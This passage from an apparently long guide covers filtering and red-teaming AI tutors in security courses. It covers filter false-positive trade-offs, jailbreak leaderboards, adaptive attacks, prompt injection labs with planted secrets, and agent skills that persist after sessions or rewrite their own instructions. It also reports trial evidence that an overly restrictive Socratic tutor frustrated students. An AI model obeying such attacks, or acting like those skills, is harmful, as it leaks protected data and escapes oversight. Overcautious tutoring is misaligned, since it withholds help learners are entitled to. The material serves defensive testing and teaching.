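There are reasons to doubt that zero. Maiorano graded the replies with a set of pattern rules, which he acknowledges could miss subtle leaks. He also tested each prompt once, in a fresh conversation, while SENSAI's students often got solutions from their tutor after several ordinary questions.

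The test also can't show whether the pipeline prevented any leaks. Maiorano didn't send the 198 blocked attacks to an unfiltered tutor, and Azure and the tutor might have stopped them, since together they stopped all 171 of the others. He also didn't send the 111 legitimate prompts to Azure and the tutor, so the pipeline's 0% FPR doesn't count any that they would have refused.

An operator who runs an open-weight model locally won't have Azure's filter, so the 71 prompts the filter stopped would reach the tutor. Nobody knows how the tutor would have answered them.

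### From rates to blocked questions

A learner whose question disappears cares about how often a blocked prompt really was an attack. This share is called precision, and it depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a is the share of prompts that are attacks, b the bypass rate and f the FPR, then

precision = a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f]

Attacks made up 77% of the prompts in the benchmark, but they are much rarer in real use. For a rough idea of the effect, we can treat the 4,984 solution requests in the SENSAI study as attacks and the other 137,542 queries as legitimate, and assume that each filter would have the same rates on these queries as in Maiorano's test. The second assumption is probably a poor one, since his prompts come from a programming tutor and he tested no security course.

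| Filter | Solution requests blocked | Honest questions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.031 | 3,070 | 4,950 | 38% |
| NeMo, balanced | 4,984 | 22,300 | 18% |
| Four-layer pipeline | 2,670 | 0 to 3,670 | 42% to 100% |
| NeMo, permissive | 4,860 | 0 to 3,670 | 57% to 100% |

The ranges in the last two rows are wide because the sample had only 111 legitimate prompts. The true FPR could be as high as 2.67%, or about 3,670 wrongly blocked questions over the semester. Prompt Guard's FPR is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.90% to 7.21%, or about 1,240 to 9,920 questions.

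Averaged over the study's 309 participants, Prompt Guard would wrongly block about 16 questions per student and balanced NeMo about 72. Beginners might be wrongly blocked more often. In the benchmark, balanced NeMo blocked six of the 21 legitimate prompts written in the persona of a curious beginner, but only one of the 22 written as a red-team tester. The groups are too small to prove a bias, but such a bias would matter in an introductory course. In Tompkins and colleagues' survey, 77% of participants said they had started with little or no knowledge of security.

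Counting every solution request as an attack also overstates the filters' precision, because real jailbreak attempts on SENSAI were probably much rarer. If they made up one query in a thousand, Prompt Guard's precision would fall to 1.7%. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, the better detector's precision similarly fell from 89.3% when one prompt in ten was an injection to 7.0% when one in a thousand was.

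By the same figures, lowering Prompt Guard's threshold from 0.05 to 0.031 would block about 108 more solution requests and about 4,950 more honest questions, or about 46 honest questions for each extra solution request. Moving NeMo from permissive to balanced would block about 183 honest questions for each extra solution request. The stricter setting is worth it only if missing one solution request does more harm than blocking that many honest questions. An operator who thinks a leaked solution is three times as bad as a refused question should therefore choose the lenient setting in both cases.

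A platform could also run the judge only on prompts that Prompt Guard flags. At a threshold of 0.01, Prompt Guard would flag about 8,100 of the semester's queries, and judging them would cost roughly $100 instead of $1,780. Few honest questions would fail both checks. But at least 36% of attacks would still get through, because the judge wouldn't check the ones that Prompt Guard missed. Maiorano didn't test this combination.

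### Honest questions that look like attacks

Security students' queries look very different from the benchmark's legitimate prompts. In the SENSAI study, 12.2% of queries contained no question, only pasted material such as terminal output, source code and error logs.

Some filters wrongly flag harmless text that contains suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, the guardrail Granite flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Two other guardrails, ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. Operators can therefore find filters that don't flag harmless text for containing these words, but such filters may also miss attacks.

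Changing the threshold may not fix the problem. On the benchmark as a whole, the better detector in *PIDS-Bench* ranked injections above harmless prompts almost perfectly, with a score of 0.9985 out of 1. But on the hard harmless prompts, no threshold brought its FPR down to 5% while still catching at least half of the injections, because some of those prompts scored higher than many real injections. The lowest FPR under that condition was 15.5%, even though the researchers chose the threshold using the correct labels.

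Prompts like these are rare in most applications but are ordinary homework in a security course, so a filter's FPR there is probably higher than the tables above show. Nobody has published a test of these filters on real questions from a security course.

### What restriction costs learners

An assistant can also be restrictive without blocking anything. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 132 students on an introductory Python course. Each student solved three short problems with one of four GPT-4o tutors, all instructed not to give complete solutions. Two tutors gave brief, direct explanations, and two were Socratic, asking only guiding questions. One tutor of each kind could see the problem and the student's code.

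| Tutor | "Helped me complete the tasks" (1 to 5) | Messages per problem | Explained the bug fully afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, sees the code | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Direct, chat only | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Socratic, sees the code | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |
| Socratic, chat only | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |

Students found the Socratic tutor that could see their code the least helpful for completing the tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. In that group, 23% also used another language model, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. That difference wasn't significant, and neither was the difference in understanding. The most common reason students gave for using another model was that the tutor's guidance was inadequate, and some said it went in circles.

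The trial may understate how many students turn to other models, because Eastwood and colleagues left out anyone who never used the assigned tutor, including any who went straight to ChatGPT.

SENSAI has the same basic design as the lowest-rated tutor and also uses GPT-4o, but it is less rigid in practice. Of the 379 final replies that Tompkins and colleagues examined, only seven mainly asked probing questions, while 176 told the student what to do next and 102 broke the problem into steps or explained a concept. An operator who makes such a tutor more strictly Socratic to prevent leaks could make it more like the one students disliked.

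None of the four tutors in the trial gave out solutions freely, so the trial can't show whether restriction itself helps. Bastani and colleagues tested both unrestricted GPT-4, which left students worse off in exams, and a tutor limited to hints. According to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), the limits removed the harm, but students learned no more than classmates who practised with a textbook and notes. That supports some restriction but gives no reason to expect further gains from ever stricter limits.

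Learners may also resist guidance however strict the tutor is. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analyses 500 conversations from restricted and unrestricted platforms and reports almost equal rates of resistance, 0.227 and 0.223. Students ignored the guidance, reworded their questions to avoid it, or asked outright for the answer. The platforms served different courses, so this is weak evidence of how changing the settings would affect a single course.

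Students who want an answer can usually get it elsewhere. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) describes giving a Socratic tutor to about 15 students in a computational physics course. The tutor worked very well for those willing to engage but was useless for those who wanted answers, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". Engelhardt has no systematic data, and only one student answered his survey.

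*Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes something similar. Among students who reported their use, 90% used ChatGPT and 80% used the course's own tutor. Some preferred general models because they answered more directly. But the course encouraged students to try several models and gave bonus points for writing about them, so these figures don't show that the tutor made students leave. In the SENSAI study, 13 students said they had switched to other resources, including the course's Discord community and ChatGPT. The true number may be higher, since course rules banned other AI tools.

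All this lowers the value of a strict filter against solution extraction. Blocking a request prevents little harm if the learner can paste the exercise into another chatbot, where staff can't see the conversation. Engelhardt concluded that restrictions on the tutor can't replace changes to assessment. He now relies on coding quizzes without AI and ten-minute interviews in which students explain their work. For the 720 students on the Arizona State course, one round of interviews would take 120 hours, so a large course might have to interview only a sample.

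### Choosing a threshold from a course's own questions

An operator can start by deciding how many wrong blocks per learner are acceptable. Participants in the SENSAI study sent an average of 445 queries each, not counting solution requests. One wrong block per student per semester would therefore require a false positive rate of about 0.22%.

To be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is below 0.22%, the operator would have to run about 1,330 legitimate questions through the filter with none wrongly blocked. A busy course can collect that many from its logs in a few days, if students have agreed to this use. The sample should cover every module and language and include the pasted terminal output that real requests contain.

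The operator should then split the questions into two sets, keeping each student's questions in the same set because people repeat their own phrasing. The operator uses the first set to choose the lowest threshold that meets the target and the second to check it once. If the filter fails the check, the operator needs new questions for the next attempt, because adjusting the threshold until it passes on the second set would repeat the problem with the 0.05 result.

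If no threshold meets the target, the operator can change what happens to a flagged prompt. Maiorano's tutor replies that the request seems to ask for a complete solution and offers to work through it step by step. A platform can instead send the question to the assistant with an instruction to give only a hint. When a flag is wrong, either response disrupts an honest learner much less than a block would, so the operator can set a lower threshold. These responses suit requests that could only spoil the exercise. For requests aimed at machines outside the lab, the platform should rely on its own records, regardless of the filter's score.

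The operator should send the same attacks to the assistant with the filter on and with it off. If the attack success rate hardly changes, the assistant's instructions and the provider's safeguards already stop most of the attacks the filter would block, and the filter may not be worth even a few wrongly blocked messages.

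## Testing the assistant with simulated attacks

Red-teaming supplies the attacks used to compare an assistant with and without its filter. Before launch, staff or hired testers attack the assistant with permission, record which attacks succeed, fix the weaknesses and test again. They repeat the tests after every change that could affect the assistant's answers, such as a new model version, an edited system prompt, a different filter threshold or a new set of exercises.

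A single setting can change how often attacks succeed. When Cisco turned on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by 44.83 percentage points.

### Permission and goals

Testers need written permission from whoever runs the platform. The permission should name the testers, the dates, the accounts and machines they may use, and a person who can stop the test. Testers should work on a copy of the platform with invented student records, because a successful attack on the live platform could expose real students' files.

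The model provider's terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, even by a customer testing its own product, so the operator should read them and get written clarification from the provider on anything unclear. Testers should use a separately approved provider account, so that a suspension is less likely to affect the class.

The goals come from the refusal policy. Each should describe an event that staff can recognise when they see it:

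- The assistant gives a working solution to a graded exercise.
- It helps attack a machine outside the lab.
- It reveals text from another learner's files.
- It runs a command outside the learner's container.

None of these tests needs a real victim. The outside machine can be a spare university server, and the other learner's file can contain a made-up phrase. If the phrase appears in a reply, the attack worked.

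### What the tests should cover

Testers who choose their own techniques tend to repeat a few familiar ones. In Giarrusso and colleagues' challenge, 51% of conversations used impersonation or a fictional scenario, while only 7% claimed special privileges. The success rates were much closer, at 15.1% and 11.0% respectively. Setting a minimum number of tests for each attack family prevents this imbalance.

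Giving a request a harmless-sounding purpose was the only technique used in successful attacks on each of the challenge's nine tasks. Every learner on a security course has such a purpose. Seven of the 110 conversations that used no technique also succeeded, and most of SENSAI's leaks followed ordinary requests for help. The test set should therefore include plain coursework conversations, with pasted errors and half-finished code, as well as recognisable attacks.

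It should also cover the languages learners use, since Maiorano's filter missed far more attacks in Portuguese than in English.

An operator can't use single-prompt tests to estimate how often multi-turn attacks will succeed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% on single prompts to 11.16% over several turns for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it fell for Amazon's three Nova models. Cisco's multi-turn attackers adapted to refusals, so the increases reflect adaptation as well as the extra turns.

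Testing seven attack families in two languages, with four goals and as both single prompts and longer conversations, gives 112 combinations. Five attempts at each would take 560 conversations.

Each attack also needs to be paired with a legitimate request that resembles it. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 expert-written attack prompts, pairs each one with a harmless prompt and reports the risk score next to the over-refusal score. It covers weapons, terrorism and crime, so staff on a security course have to write their own pairs. They could pair a request to exploit an outside server with a request to exploit the learner's assigned machine, and an encoded instruction to the assistant with an encoded cookie from a web exercise. Staff run both prompts before and after a repair to check that it blocks the attack without also blocking the legitimate request.

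### People, scanners and attacking models

Garak, an open-source scanner maintained by NVIDIA, sends a model large sets of attack prompts and uses automated detectors to check the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT can also run scripted attacks, and it can have one model write prompts for another and revise them over several turns. Another option is DeepEval, which CyberLLMInstruct used in its fine-tuning tests.

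| Testers | What they find best | Main cost | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | False stories, flaws in course rules, slow persuasion | Hours of skilled work | Techniques they don't know or like |
| Automated scanners | Known attacks, old failures that return | Model calls and checking of flags | Attacks that depend on this course or this defence |
| Attacking models | Rewordings that get past a particular defence | Many calls per goal, plus setup | Gaps that need knowledge of the course |

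Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 students two hours each, and the students broke the assistant in 185 conversations, or about 1.9 per person-hour. The target model had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger assistant would probably take longer to break.

Running the attacks is cheap. SENSAI's model cost about 1.1 cents per message in its first year. At that price, 200 single-prompt attempts at each of five goals would cost about $11, plus the cost of the attacking model. But a person would need about 33 hours to read the 1,000 replies at two minutes each.

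A scanner is a sensible way to begin, and an operator can run it overnight after each change. Human testers can then concentrate on attacks specific to the course, such as a false claim that staff have released the solutions. An attacking model can try variations of the attempts that came closest to succeeding.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the largest public comparison of the cost of breaking commercial models. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompt patterns that an attacker can reuse for most harmful requests in a subject. The subjects were cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons.

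They broke public jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as ways to frame a request or encode it. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers then narrowed them down for each model and subject:

1. Try the combination on eight harmful requests, and keep it if at least half succeed.
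2. Try it on 24 different requests, and again keep it if at least half succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests for the subject, and count it as universal if at least 75% succeed.

The cyber requests covered stolen credentials, denial of service, data theft, malware, network intrusion and privilege escalation. Experts reviewed half of them to check that they had little legitimate use. The jailbreak counts below cover all five subjects.

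| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one for cyber | Plain cyber requests blocked before the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $581 | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $206 | 0% |

The expert's combinations became universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Timm and colleagues found that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random combinations, but more effectively, and didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. Instructors without such an expert can therefore still use random combinations to learn a lot about where their assistant is weak, but they will underestimate how weak it is.

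The estimated costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, tests one combination at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable:

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the eight-request test, V is the number of combinations tested, W is the number expected to pass both that test and the final one, and R corrects for near-duplicates. The attacker needs 103 requests to have an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85% and at most a 5% chance of accepting one with a true success rate of only 75%.

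FAR.AI also publishes simpler averages, which divide the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. Across all subjects, the averages are $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok on cyber alone, which seems to be a simple average too, and calls cyber the model's weakest subject. By the fuller estimate, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok was jailbroken. The choice of method changes the order of the subjects but not the order of the models.

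The $14,200 figure reflects the limits of the test, since nobody found a universal jailbreak to price. Every model and subject without a universal jailbreak has the same figure, although the actual price presumably differs between models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that another jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for developers. No known or easily found version of these jailbreaks should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or the four kinds of weapon from their models. Timm and colleagues argue that a developer whose model fails has neglected defences that others already use, but that passing doesn't prove a model is secure. They recommend several layers of defence, including monitoring the model's reasoning and its internal signals. An operator using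 a commercial API can add input and output filters but usually has to rely on the provider for both kinds of monitoring.

The leaderboard is useful for ruling models out, but it isn't enough to choose one for a course. Timm and colleagues tested no legitimate requests, so a model that refused every security question would get a perfect score. The two strongest models had filters that blocked most or all of the plain cyber requests, and such filters can block exploit exercises too. FAR.AI didn't test solution extraction, which is much more common in a course than attempts to get help with a real attack.

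Results also go out of date quickly. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own index. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 High in third place.

### Checking the grader

Most test suites use a program to decide which attacks succeeded, because carefully reading thousands of replies after every change is impractical. The simplest graders search for phrases, a method that probably inflated the refusal counts in Campbell and colleagues' study. FAR.AI's instructions to its human graders describe other sources of error. A reply can open with an apology and then give everything the attacker wanted, or open with "Sure" and give nothing useful. It can also answer a different harmful request from the one in the test.

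FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply three times, on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the reply passed all three. Staff then graded 600 replies by hand. Two people graded a fifth of these independently and agreed well (kappa 0.80). The automated grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that people considered failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. On cyber requests, it wrongly flagged none of the 92 failed attacks and missed 5 of the 44 successful ones.

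A grader that misses successful jailbreaks makes a model look safer than it is. If the grader misses 11.4% of successes, as it did on cyber requests, a jailbreak would have to work on about 85% of requests to score 75%.

The overall miss rate is probably an underestimate, however. For the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. Of the 206 unflagged replies, 58 were successful jailbreaks. If most replies in the full test were unflagged, a larger share of the successes would be unflagged than in this balanced sample. Reviewers also rechecked only the 84 cases where the grader and the first human label disagreed. This raised agreement from 86% to 89%, but it couldn't reveal cases where both were wrong.

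An operator can avoid the sampling problem by weighting the results. Suppose the grader flags 50 of 1,000 replies. Staff read all 50 and find 28 real leaks. They then read a random fifth of the other 950 and find two more leaks, which suggests about ten among all 950. The best estimate is therefore 38 leaks, of which the grader missed about a quarter. Its 22 false alarms are only 2.3% of the harmless replies but 44% of the replies it flagged, so staff should read a flagged reply before changing anything in response.

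Staff should grade replies without seeing the program's grades, and two people should grade some of the same replies. If the two often disagree, staff should clarify the definition of a leak before concluding that the program grades poorly.

A more capable judge still benefits from guidance. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations. It recognised 60 as jailbreak attempts, and 71 when its instructions described the attack families. The test contained no innocent conversations, so it is unknown whether the descriptions also made GPT-5 flag more honest users.

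Leaked solutions are easier to detect in security courses because many of the exercises can be checked automatically. Staff can run the assistant's suggested command or script in a fresh container and see whether it captures the flag. If it does, the assistant has leaked a working solution, however the reply is worded. Otherwise, someone still has to check whether the reply gave away the key step.

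### Why a fixed list overstates safety

A list of known attacks becomes an easier test as it ages. Providers patch prompts that circulate widely, which is why FAR.AI rewrote public jailbreaks before using them. Staff also adjust their own filters until the listed prompts fail, but reworded versions may still work.

A fixed list of attacks also can't adapt to the assistant's replies, whereas a learner who gets a refusal can reword the request, change the story or ask for a smaller piece. Adaptive attacks do the same. Nasr and colleagues used them to break 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

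These results show that a near-zero result on a fixed list is weak evidence of security. A learner would not necessarily break the same defences as easily, since the researchers had expertise and large budgets. In a weaker test of 39 models, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, still found that none did as well under jailbreak attack as on its ordinary safety tests.

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its leaderboard because running them for every combination and request would have cost too much. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. Cost is much less of an obstacle for a course operator, who has only a handful of goals to test.

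To make a test adaptive, the operator gives the testers what a determined learner could know by the end of term: the system prompt, the filter's messages and any prompts that classmates have shared. Each tester gets a fixed number of attempts per goal and uses each reply to revise the next attempt. The operator should report the number of attempts before the first success as well as the overall success rate, because an assistant that leaks a solution on the third attempt needs a different fix from one that leaks it on the 150th.

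### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a test of n independent attempts finds no successes. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't comfortably rule out:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 300 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. None of the 171 prompts that got past Maiorano's filter obtained part of a solution, so his upper bound would be about 1.75%, even if his grader made no mistakes and his prompts were independent. The approximation is poor for very small tests. If all five attempts from one attack family in one language fail, the exact upper bound is still 45%, so the result is very weak evidence that the assistant resists those attacks.

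A low upper bound on the success rate can also allow many successful attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations for its two strongest models, so the success rate for combinations drawn this way could still be 0.3%. At that rate, 100 million combinations would include 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, grows quickly even when p is small.

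| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.3% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 98.2% |

Published attack success rates often cover several attempts rather than one. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model weaknesses in December. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, the rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%. Comparing Gemini's 2.3% with another model's rate for a single prompt would therefore make Gemini look more vulnerable, relative to the other model, than it is.

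The formulas also give the required test size. If each learner may make 20 attempts and the operator wants a learner's overall chance of success to be at most 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.26%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,170 test attempts without a successful jailbreak, or roughly 58 for each attempt a learner may make.

Real attempts aren't independent, so a learner's chance of success can be lower or higher than the table suggests. Suppose one prompt in 200 always works and the other 199 never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, but a learner who picks one prompt at random and sends it 200 times still has only a 0.5% chance of success. A learner who uses each refusal to improve the next prompt could do much better than the table suggests. Learners also talk to each other, so if one shares a working prompt on the course's chat server, hundreds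 of successes can follow.

The same problem also weakens the test. If staff write 30 attack templates and make ten small variations of each, the 300 prompts may not be 300 independent trials. If the variations of a template all succeed or fail together, the upper bound is close to 10% rather than 1%. FAR.AI's cost estimate allows for this by giving less weight to jailbreaks that share most of their building blocks. A course can more simply report the number of templates next to the number of prompts.

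### Severity, repair and retesting

Testers usually find more problems than staff can fix before the term starts, so the operator must decide which to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a shared scale for cyber jailbreaks that resembles CVSS, the common severity score for software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives 0 to 3 points for each of four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Anthropic has published an early draft of its own scale.

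The first of these scores limits the others, so most failures of a training assistant would score very low on the scale. Leaking an exercise solution gives criminals nothing new, and neither does helping with an attack when other models would readily give the same help. Course staff care about both kinds of failure, so they need a scale based on their own refusal policy.

| Severity | Example | What the operator does |
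|---|---|---|
| Critical | The assistant attacks an outside machine or reveals another learner's files | Switches off the tool or the assistant until staff have fixed it |
| High | A short, reusable prompt gets full solutions to graded exercises | Fixes it before launch |
| Medium | One exercise leaks after many attempts | Fixes or replaces the exercise during the term |
| Low | The assistant answers an off-topic question or repeats its system prompt | Records it |

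A solution leak should get a higher severity rating if the prompt that causes it is easy to use. A prompt that any student can copy does far more damage than one that an expert needs an hour to adapt to each exercise.

Repairs work best when they address the cause of a failure as directly as possible. If the assistant revealed another learner's file, the operator should remove its access to that file before rewriting the system prompt. If it solved an exercise from a pasted description, restricting its permissions won't help, and staff may have to change the exercise or accept the leak. If it followed a disguised instruction, the repair should cover that kind of disguise, not just the tester's wording. Timm and colleagues advise turning each successful attack into a template so that testers can later try the same idea in other forms.

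If testers get past the provider's own safeguards, the operator should report it to the provider privately and keep the prompt out of course channels. AI Frontiers argues that developers need better ways for outsiders to report jailbreaks, so staff should find out in advance where to send a report. It also says that an alleged cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. The model has since returned, but a course that depends on one model should keep a tested replacement ready.

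Every failure then goes into a regression suite, which reruns old attacks after each change to check that earlier fixes still work. For each attack, staff should save the full conversation, any attached files, the exercise, the model version, the settings and the expected result. MLCommons (2026) plans to write its attacks as code so that others can regenerate and check the test cases, and a course can do the same with its templates. The suite should also include the legitimate requests paired with the attacks. Because it contains working attacks, the suite needs the same protection as exam questions.

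A model's answers vary between runs, so one clean rerun isn't enough. If an old attack still works one time in five, a single rerun will miss it 80% of the time. Fourteen reruns bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

An update can fix one weakness and leave others unchanged or make them worse. Grok 4.5 removed all ten biological jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as before in each of the other four subjects. The operator should therefore rerun the whole suite after an update, not just the tests related to the change.

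The regression suite is a fixed list of attacks, and staff will have repaired the assistant with exactly those attacks in mind. They can use it to check that old failures haven't returned, but they need fresh adaptive tests to find new ones, preferably run by people who didn't write the defences. [Learners can do some of that work] on a separate practice assistant with nothing real to protect.

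## Letting learners attack a practice assistant

A practice assistant is a chatbot that course staff build for learners to break. Learners try to make it reveal a planted secret or ignore its instructions. They then work out why their attacks succeeded and repair the chatbot. The exercise teaches them how these systems fail and gives staff new attacks to try on the live assistant.

The practice assistant should share nothing with the live one. It needs its own provider account, as staff testers do, and its own logs, so that staff can tell assigned attacks from attempts on the real system. A different name and colour scheme will stop some learners from attacking the wrong chatbot.

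### A target with nothing real in it

At its 2026 summer institute, a George Washington University programme gave teachers a ready-made package containing a deliberately weak study assistant to attack (AI in Cybersecurity Education, *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio*, 2026). The assistant looks up its answers in a small collection of documents, some less trustworthy than others. The collection includes canaries, which are obviously fake secrets planted as targets. Participants try to extract secrets directly, get past the assistant's instructions, and abuse its document search.

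The assistant runs on Llama 3.1 8B, which participants download into Google Colab, a service for running code through a browser. They don't need an API key, and no model provider can suspend them for the attacks, though Google still hosts the session. The rules that participants attack are in the prompts, so they can swap in another model and test how well it follows the same rules.

In *Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, a 2026 lab that takes four to five hours, students build the vulnerable service themselves. They put a fake API key in the system prompt, add tools for sending email and deleting records, and let the model summarise any web page, which allows indirect injection. The tools are stubs that only print what they would have done.

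Two parts of that service can still cause real trouble. The summariser fetches web pages, so a student could have it fetch an address inside the university's network. One of the required attacks also makes a single request cost far more than it should. Staff can limit the summariser to pages that students host for the lab. To control spending, they can either run a local model or set a cap with the provider.

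The forbidden output that learners try to elicit should also be harmless. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI, notes that red-teaming can expose people to toxic and violent content. The organisers of the HackAPrompt competition avoided this by having players make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. This also let a program judge the results, as Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues explain in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023).

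### Rules before the first attack

*Red-Team Your Own LLM API* allows students to attack only the service they built and host, because probing another company's product is unauthorised testing. Less strict course notes at Loyola Marymount University invite students to try prompt injection on a public language-model service without causing harm. Students can't be sure of avoiding harm, since a successful attack might expose someone else's data. The provider might also suspend their accounts. The class should use a local model unless a provider has given written permission.

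Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They found that instructions for human testers often listed things the testers must not do. A class handout should also list what learners must not do, and include the practical details found in a staff tester's permission.

Students will probably use other AI tools to think of attacks, so the handout also needs a rule about that. AI in Cybersecurity Education describes a lab that lets participants brainstorm with AI agents and gives 15 of its 100 points for documentation, honest evidence and disclosing this help. If a student finds a flaw in the model itself or the software that runs it, staff should report it privately, as they would a flaw they found in their own tests.

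### Repairing the assistant

In *Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, students spend 90 minutes on at least 12 attacks and another 90 on defences. They remove secrets from the system prompt, restrict the tools, check each tool call, mark untrusted text, clean the output and cap spending. They then rerun every attack and record which defence stopped it.

This last step would teach students more if they left the fake key in place, switched on the other defences one at a time, and removed the key last. Once the key is gone, every attempt to extract it fails for that reason, so students learn nothing about the other defences against that attack.

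The lab's sample test is also worth discussing in class, because finding its two mistakes can teach students something about grading attacks. The test fails any reply that contains the fake key or the words "system prompt". It would therefore pass a reply that spelled the key backwards and fail a polite refusal that used those words.

Both labs reward explanation. *AI in Cybersecurity Education* gives the most points, 25, for analysing causes and defences. *Red-Team Your Own LLM API* gives 15% of the grade for a write-up in which students honestly report which attacks still get through, and it counts any claim to have solved prompt injection as a wrong answer.

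Other courses also combine attack and defence. *Words As Weapons*, a conference tutorial, follows each attack scenario with a defence. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a course in which students attack vulnerable applications after building some of their own. EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for technology in higher education, scheduled four 90-minute sessions around mock university chatbots, with two on attacks, one on defences, and one on logs and governance.

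In the EDUCAUSE sessions, participants test their defences against the attacks they recorded earlier. A class with time to spare could include adaptive attacks by adding a round in which teams attack each other's repaired assistants.

Staff should end the session with a debriefing on which attacks worked, why they worked, and what students would need permission to do outside the lab. Anyone who saw unpleasant output can also mention it then.

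### What classes have measured

In a 2026 pilot reported in the Journal of Cybersecurity Education Research and Practice, Dominic Wilson had 16 graduate students attack a purpose-built platform over two weeks. The platform ran open models locally and added retrieved documents to their prompts. Students tried to get around the models' safety training and exploit weaknesses in how the models protected private information. The average quiz score after the module was 88%, and 90% of students said they felt more confident.

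These results are encouraging but weak. A score from after the module can't show how much students learned without a score from before it, and students who feel confident may not be able to find or fix a flaw. The 90% can't be an exact share of all 16 students, because 14 would be 87.5% and 15 would be 93.75%. Either some students didn't answer or Wilson rounded the figure.

Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, surveyed students before and after a classroom activity. A skill is an add-on for an AI agent, made up of plain-language instructions, settings and sometimes code. Students had to decide whether to approve, reject or require changes to three skills. They first examined each skill themselves, then ran a security scanner and revised their recommendation.

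Each of the three skills was useful but had one risky power. One could add instructions to its own file for later sessions, another could act without asking, and the third kept running after the session ended. The code was harmless, so students could find the risk only by reading the instructions and settings. Wen and colleagues observed that students who found nothing wrong with the code tended to conclude the skill was safe.

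Of the 22 students enrolled, 11 answered both surveys. Their average confidence rose on all four questions, by 1.0 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. After the activity, six said that auditing a skill meant checking the agent's behaviour as well as its code.

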